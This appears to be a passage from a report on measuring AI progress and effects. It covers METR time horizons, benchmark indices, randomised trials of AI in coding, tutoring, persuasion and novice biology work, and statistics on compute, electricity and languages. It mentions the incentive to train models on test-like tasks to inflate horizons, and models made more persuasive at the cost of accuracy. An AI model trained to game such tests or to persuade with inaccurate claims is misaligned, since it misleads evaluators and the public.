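METR uses human working time as its unit. The version of its test that it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

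1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. This is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the agent should succeed four times in five.

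The curve is logistic. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, then

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how much its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points determine a logistic curve of success against task length. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 25 minutes to 1 to 1 at 137 minutes. That is a drop of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in log-odds over log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.45 doublings of task length, so the slope β is about 0.57 per doubling. On this curve, GPT-5 should succeed on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be only about half a minute. METR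 does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, and rerunning a failed task will often produce another failure.

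### How fast the scales have risen

On the Panel's chart, the best index score rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The time horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. Both scales point to faster progress, with the rate rising by a factor of 1.9 on the index but only 1.4 on the horizon. At the later rates, the index gains about six points each time the horizon doubles.

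Other estimates differ because they start at different dates. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. An analyst who chooses the start of the "fast" period after seeing the data can make the change look sharper than it was. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting acceleration assumes a single turning point, whereas real progress may speed up gradually.

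The table gives some of the 50% horizons for leading models. They come from different versions of METR's test, so only the large differences are reliable.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
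| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the rate on the Panel's chart.

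The two scales usually agree. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compares time horizons with combined benchmark scores similar in type to the index. Among 14 recent reasoning models, the scores accounted for 98% of the variation in horizons. This makes it less likely that the trend is due to an error in METR's arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because both scales depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

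METR has also used the index to look for acceleration at Anthropic. It found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

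### What extrapolation does

Small differences in the doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. The table starts with a four-hour horizon and assumes a constant growth rate.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 40 hours | 406 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 256 hours |
| 4.6 months | 24 hours | 149 hours |
| 6.6 months | 14 hours | 50 hours |
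| 7 months | 13 hours | 43 hours |

In two years, an agent that can now do half a day's work would be able to do more than six working weeks' worth if the doubling time is four months, or about one week's worth if it is seven months.

An employer who needs more reliable work would have to wait longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 2.45 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap stays the same and both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does.

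The faster trend did better in 2026. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. By March, Cotra considered the January forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours. Five hours would grow to 40 in a year if the horizon doubled every four months, but only to 16 if it doubled every seven.

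The starting point can be as uncertain as the rate. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12 times the lower, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. A single reading at that length is therefore weak evidence of whether one model is better than another.

The rate may not stay constant either. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their attempts, takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets. METR (2026) describes an opposing argument, that growth must eventually outpace any fixed doubling time because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. There is little data on when that would start.

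### Software tests and real work

METR's tasks come from a narrow part of the economy and are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, automatic checks and no need to consult a colleague. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, and it expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

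The time a task takes humans does not always predict how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video tasks, and cites later research by Mertens and colleagues that found the same on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relationship is weak, a horizon in hours has little meaning, even if the models are improving.

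In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for open-ended work because a computer cannot immediately check the results.

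*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a sharper criticism by comparing horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. For the same models, the horizons Naam projected from index scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

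Conversion errors may account for some of the gap, because Naam's figures are projections rather than METR measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. These objections make the exact ratios doubtful, but Naam is probably right about the direction. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks, and OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

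### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

As models improve, fewer of METR's tasks are hard enough to test them. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* had already objected that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most for the models available at the time. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and a developer could train a model on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage but does not remove the incentive to train models for the test.

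Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR had no valid measured human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The measured times may be too short or too long. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR averages only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in four hours and two give up, METR records four hours, although a typical professional might need much longer. This makes AI horizons look too short. But METR's contractors are new to each project, and an employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so the horizons look too long as a guide to work inside a company.

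*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more reliable because a constant error cancels out. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, horizons of two and four hours should be one and two hours, but the horizon has still doubled once. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

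Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, in how task length relates to difficulty. They fitted a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line and found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. This is a reason to distrust ratios such as the newsletter Understanding AI's calculation that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. That figure compares how long the tasks took people, which is not proportional to how difficult they are for a model.

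The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far. They warn that the relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the limit of the data they used.

### The OECD's levels of human ability

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) compares AI with people in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction, creativity, vision and handling objects. It describes five levels for each area, from level 1, which covers problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, at which AI can match the full range of human ability. It rates the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving.

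These descriptions are more useful than an index value to an education minister who wants to know which human skills AI still lacks. They also cover social and physical abilities that METR's tasks omit. But experts have to judge which level fits, and the steps between levels are unequal, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from them. AI could also improve greatly within level 3 without its rating changing, and the scale doesn't cover abilities beyond those of people. Assessors could repeat the exercise every few years to check whether progress is broad, if several experts rate each area separately and publish their reasons.

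### A counterpart to the temperature record

The researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the air. Nguyen and Fithian object that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas carbon dioxide is a physical quantity measured directly. Global temperature is a closer parallel, since climate scientists also had to estimate it by combining readings from many instruments.

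By that standard, the Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to a long record, even though METR's hours are easier to understand. METR needs people to complete longer and longer tasks. If it asked four people to attempt each of 20 tasks that take a month (160 hours), it would have to pay for 12,800 hours of skilled work, or more than six years of one person's time. Models might have improved further before it finished. Epoch AI can extend the index by adding a harder benchmark, as long as some models have been tested on both that benchmark and older ones.

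The index would still need to be more stable. Epoch AI periodically updates the set of results, so an old model's value can change even if no one retests that model. An assessment could freeze a numbered version each year and publish the raw scores behind it. When the method changed, analysts could calculate the whole series with both the old and new methods. METR did something similar in January 2026. It had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks, so it joined their old readings to the new series and checked the trend, which still had a doubling time of 196 days. METR also publishes its raw data, so outsiders could test its method and propose a better one.

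Unlike a degree, an index point will always depend for its meaning on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If most new benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the index will rise fastest when models improve at those. The UN Panel could reduce this problem by publishing separate values for broad fields and languages, and by giving METR's 50% and 80% horizons next to the software value so readers can see what a gain means in hours of work.

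The Panel would also have to consider who controls the measurements. Both scales come from private organisations that could stop publishing them, and developers can influence what is published. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A national institute that ran the same tasks on its own copy of an open-weight model could publish the results without the developer's approval.

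## Experiments that measure AI's effect on people

Benchmarks and time horizons describe what a model does when testers give it a task directly. But most of AI's benefits and harms depend on how people use it, and a person may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or never open the tool. A model that scores 90% on mathematics problems may teach a student nothing if it only gives them the solutions. To measure AI's uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it, researchers have to test people.

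Researchers can't measure AI's effect just by comparing people who use it with people who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona whose schools had an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it did better in the year-end test than similar students who used it less. But the students who practised more may have been keener on mathematics, and might have done better even without Goblins.

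### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets AI. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in motivation, ability and everything else, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance and register it publicly. If they measured 20 outcomes of a tool that had no effect, about one would look statistically significant by chance, and they could report only that one.

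Suppose researchers give 200 volunteers a task and let a random half of them use AI. Of the 100 people with AI, 40 succeed, compared with 30 of the 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, which makes the success rate 1.33 times as high. The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or 6.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 23 points. AI may have helped a great deal or done slight harm. With 800 volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would run from 3 to 17 points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that AI had helped.

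In education, researchers usually give the effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

### Software work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The trial, conducted for METR, recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects where they had worked for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

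AI slowed the developers down, even though their main tools included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon of about 50 minutes on METR's own test suggested that it would help with short programming jobs. Unlike the people METR timed for that test, these developers already knew their code, and they had to meet their projects' quality standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 such features of the setting as possible causes of the slowdown.

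METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

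Holding back tasks where AI helps makes the measured time saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 14%. Time also became harder to measure, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

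Other evidence suggests larger gains but is weaker. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The difference makes sense because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that error, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

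Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. AI very likely speeds up programmers now, but nobody has a good measurement of how much.

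A repeatable trial would need a fixed set of tasks, which METR lists among its alternatives, so that developers can't choose which ones to submit. The organisers should also publish how many people refused to take part. By 2030, hardly anyone may be willing to work without AI. The organisers could prepare for this in 2027 by adding a third group that uses an open-weight model and archiving that model. Developers in 2030 could then work with either the archived model or a current one, and the archived model would make the two trials comparable.

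### Learning

Trials of AI in schools have to measure learning separately from performance during practice, because gains in practice can be mistaken for learning. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye. While practising mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutor reduced this harm.

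Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in normal courses. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, covers an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around Google's AI model Gemini. Oreopoulos and Low studied students in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics and used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo (*One Click Away*). Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, chosen at random, an AI assistant for their course sites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

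| Trial | What researchers randomised | How much students used the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 48 classes in 12 schools | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Tennessee | 53 year groups in 18 schools | The median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| Maryland | 30 instructors | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in final grades, among sections of the same course |

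The Sierra Leone result is encouraging but imprecise, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The margin was 0.23 SD either way because the researchers assigned whole classes, and students in one class share a teacher. Assigning the 1,763 students individually would have reduced it to about 0.09 SD. Stronger students gained more, with an estimated gain of about 0.45 SD for a student one SD above the average and 0.06 SD for a student one SD below. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write and run the tests.

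The gains in Tennessee were about the same as those Khan Academy achieves without an AI tutor. In most sessions where students made a mistake, they did not get help from Khanmigo, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial compared ordinary remedial lessons with the website and tutor combined, so Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out that the tutor contributed something. The trial is still strong evidence that giving students a tutor does not mean they will use it. At about $15 per student each year, the programme may be worth buying just for the practice it gives students.

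The Maryland result is hard to believe as it stands. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that very few students used the assistant and that only two instructors ended the term with it in tutoring mode. If the whole effect came through the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%. Liu and colleagues also found that students with access participated much less in online course activities, and suggest the assistant displaced those activities. But with only 15 instructors in each group, differences in teaching and marking could explain a good deal of the gap between the groups. Across all the courses in the trial, the fall in grades was 0.29 SD and was not significant at the usual 5% level.

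University teachers got a much better result when they designed the AI themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers mostly used supervised paper exams, in which students could not use AI, so the gain should reflect what students had learned.

The trials also show why an assessment should record effects in SD instead of "months of learning". Google and Fab AI equate their 0.26 SD effect in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The organisation that commissioned the Arizona study equated 0.11 SD with about three months, but the same effect would be six to nine months on the scale used for Sierra Leone.

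*StudentBench* (2026) comes closest to a baseline that researchers can repeat. It randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI models as they appear. Later researchers can use the human-tutored and untutored groups as fixed points of comparison. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. But the study arranged the tutoring sessions, so it can't show how many students would seek help in an ordinary school. A baseline for schools would need a trial like the one in Tennessee, with a record of how much students used the tutor and a test without AI some months later.

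### Persuasion

Researchers can test political persuasion on far more people, because each conversation takes minutes and they can measure the outcome immediately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared their views with those of people who had no such conversation.

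Post-training, which is further training after a model's main training, made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions in the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. These percentages are increases in how far the models shifted opinion, not the share of people who changed their minds. If a model normally moves opinion by 8 points, a 51% increase makes that about 12 points. Both methods mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. A general capability score is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a model is, since a modest model with the right training could be more persuasive than a more capable one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

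These experiments measure what people say after a conversation they agreed to have in a study. Outside a study, people can close the chat window, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and the opposing side, so a shift of 12 points on a rating scale may change few votes.

This experiment would be fairly cheap to repeat every two or three years with the same scale and instructions. Researchers would have to replace some of the statements, because a tax dispute in 2027 may be settled by 2030. They could include an archived model in each round to check whether the public had become harder to persuade or the models had become more persuasive. They should also check the accuracy of the models' claims each time and ask participants for their views again after a month.

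### Biological misuse

Models do well on written biology tests, raising concern that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this concern in a laboratory. For up to eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks chosen to represent skills needed to produce a virus. Seventy-seven of them, selected at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know who had used AI.

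Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

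Across all the tasks combined, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for this kind of novice with the models of mid-2025, but it does not show that there was no uplift.

Novices gained much more in a study of computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

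The two studies differ mainly in what people had to do. A benchmark question is clearly written, often by an expert, and the model only has to answer it. A novice has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a manual skill better than text can. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note that better training in using AI might have changed this.

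A government institute could repeat the laboratory trial every few years with the same tasks and pass marks, and keep the details confidential. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. They would need fewer if they recorded how far each person got, since everyone contributes to that measure. They would also have to keep AI out of the comparison group's internet access, which will become harder as more search engines and websites build it in.

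### What trials miss

AI models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If time horizons double every 4.6 months, they grew by a factor of about 2.5 in that time. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was well behind the leading models by the time the results appeared in October 2026. During the Sierra Leone trial, Google let its model change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro because a real school would have got the update too. That makes the result more realistic, but nobody can tell which model produced the gain.

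A better model could overturn the laboratory result within a year, but the Tennessee students' reluctance to ask for help had more to do with the students than with the model's ability, and may persist until somebody redesigns the tutor. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

Volunteers may also differ from the people an assessment is about. Most participants in the laboratory trial were Boston-area undergraduates paid by the hour. An attacker might have more time, more money or an experienced partner. The trial also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, so its result could overestimate or underestimate the real danger.

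According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, research on AI's economic effects concentrates on rich countries, large firms and formal work. A trial with American software developers is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a market trader in Lagos who uses it to keep accounts. Education is a partial exception. Besides the Sierra Leone trial, Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools, where a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp produced a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations. In August 2026, Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga registered a trial of the Gemini tool for science lessons in India (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*).

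Researchers can't ethically let trial participants attempt a real attack, so they have to measure skills that an attacker would need instead. Even if they could watch 1,000 people try and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would be alarming if many people tried. An average can also obscure a large effect on a few people. If AI did nothing for 99 novices and made the hundredth capable of an attack, the average success rate would rise by only one percentage point.

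## Statistics on AI in use

A trial can show what an AI tutor did for students in a few schools, but an assessment also needs statistics on ordinary use, such as how many of the world's students use an AI tutor and what they ask it. National statistical offices survey households and firms using published methods, but many of their surveys are too small or too general to detect AI's effects. Companies know how many accounts they have and how much they earn, but they decide what to publish and how to count it. The most detailed record of how people use AI is their conversations with chatbots, which AI developers hold and outsiders rarely see.

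### Six candidate series

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took its figures on use from other organisations. Its figures on computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched public sources for large clusters of AI chips. For models, it cited the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It adapted a map of language coverage from EquATE, a project on fair access to AI, and took spending figures from Epoch AI. The usual figure for electricity use comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026).

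| Series | Latest value | Source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over a billion people a week | UN Panel | Nobody knows how many people use several services |
| Computing power by country | United States 75%, China 15% (March 2025) | Pilz and colleagues | Covers 10–20% of world capacity |
| Notable models in 2025 | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 | Stanford HAI | Compilers choose which models count |
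| Language coverage | 0.02 to 0.89, depending on the country | EquATE | Counts datasets and models, not their quality |
| Electricity | About 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 | IEA | Covers all data centres, not only AI |
| Spending on infrastructure | About $770 billion in 2026 (projected) | UN Panel | Five American companies only |

The total number of AI users is uncertain. OpenAI reports almost a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and several competitors report hundreds of millions, but the UN Panel notes that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. For example, three services with 900 million, 400 million and 300 million weekly users would together reach 1.6 billion people if nobody used more than one, but only 900 million if everyone on the two smaller services also used the largest. Household surveys of which services people used in the past week would narrow that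 range. They could also measure how much people used each service, since someone who asks for one recipe and a programmer who runs agents all day each count as one weekly user.

The spending figure covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, which spent roughly $150 billion in 2023. It includes everything these companies build, such as Amazon's warehouses. The $770 billion is a forecast for all of 2026. Actual spending in the first quarter was equivalent to about $650 billion a year.

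The UN Panel reports that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. But companies count sales differently. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's usual method gives about $50 billion. A total that adds the two companies' published figures may therefore mix two definitions.

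### Computing power and electricity

Pilz and colleagues added up the advertised performance of the chips in each cluster they found. If those clusters hold 15% of the world's capacity, the American ones account for about 11% of world capacity (0.75 × 15) and the others about 4%. The locations of the remaining 85% are unknown, so the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power only if the missing clusters are spread across countries in much the same way as the known ones.

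Pilz and colleagues think their list is broadly representative, but China's share is harder to trust. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. In *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the data, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues anonymized the Chinese systems and rounded their specifications, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

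China's share is lower when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It estimates that the five American companies in the spending figure owned 71%. The gap between 15% and 5% may exist partly because the ownership data are more recent and more complete, and partly because some companies own chips in other countries.

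A baseline should record where AI chips are and who owns them. Governments need to know the first to plan power lines and the second to assess their risk of losing access to AI. Neither figure shows who uses the chips, because customers can rent them from abroad.

The shares will also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about thirteenfold between March 2025 and May 2027, when the UN Panel's next annual report is due. More than 90% of the capacity in 2027 would have been added after the 2025 count.

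Newer counts are more complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of world capacity in September 2026. If the UN Panel switches to such a source, it should also use that source to recalculate the 2025 shares.

The electricity total of 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) overstates AI's use because it includes data centres that store emails, films and bank records. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at its peak. If they ran at full capacity all year, they would use 259 TWh (29.6 gigawatts × 8,760 hours), or 53% of the total. AI's share in 2025 was probably well below that, because some of the capacity opened during the year and data centres seldom run at their limit.

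The IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh of electricity by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 TWh. Nobody will be able to check the AI figure properly unless operators start reporting AI's electricity use separately. The UN Panel found no standard way of reporting AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle, from mining minerals to scrapping old hardware.

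### Models and languages

The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, according to Stanford HAI. The UN Panel cites the same Stanford report but gives 59 and 35, and doesn't explain the difference. The counts may differ because Stanford HAI used Epoch AI's list from 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models from earlier years. The American total is about 1.7 times the Chinese one in both versions, so this ratio is more reliable than the individual counts.

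Late additions to the list can also distort the trend. Stanford HAI reports fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but models from 2025 have had the least time to be added. A baseline should therefore give the date of the list as well as the year of the models.

Epoch AI's list of notable models includes those that, for example, advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations, so a modest model that thousands of nurses rely on in one country might never qualify. Companies dominate this kind of work, producing 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, while universities working alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

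Language coverage is harder to put in one number. EquATE measures it by the datasets and models available for each language on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and gives each country the score of its best-served native language. A country with one well-served language and fifty neglected ones therefore gets a high score.

Availability also doesn't show whether the models work. The UN Panel reports that machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A more useful series would count the people who speak a language in which the best model passes a test of medical and everyday tasks. The test would use the same tasks in each language, and native speakers would check the translations.

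### Young workers and the problem of attribution

Employment statistics are much older and better than statistics on AI, but many things affect jobs. An assessment therefore has to work out how much of any change in employment AI caused, as climate scientists had to do for warming. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes a common approach in which researchers estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI and compare this with records of how many people work in it.

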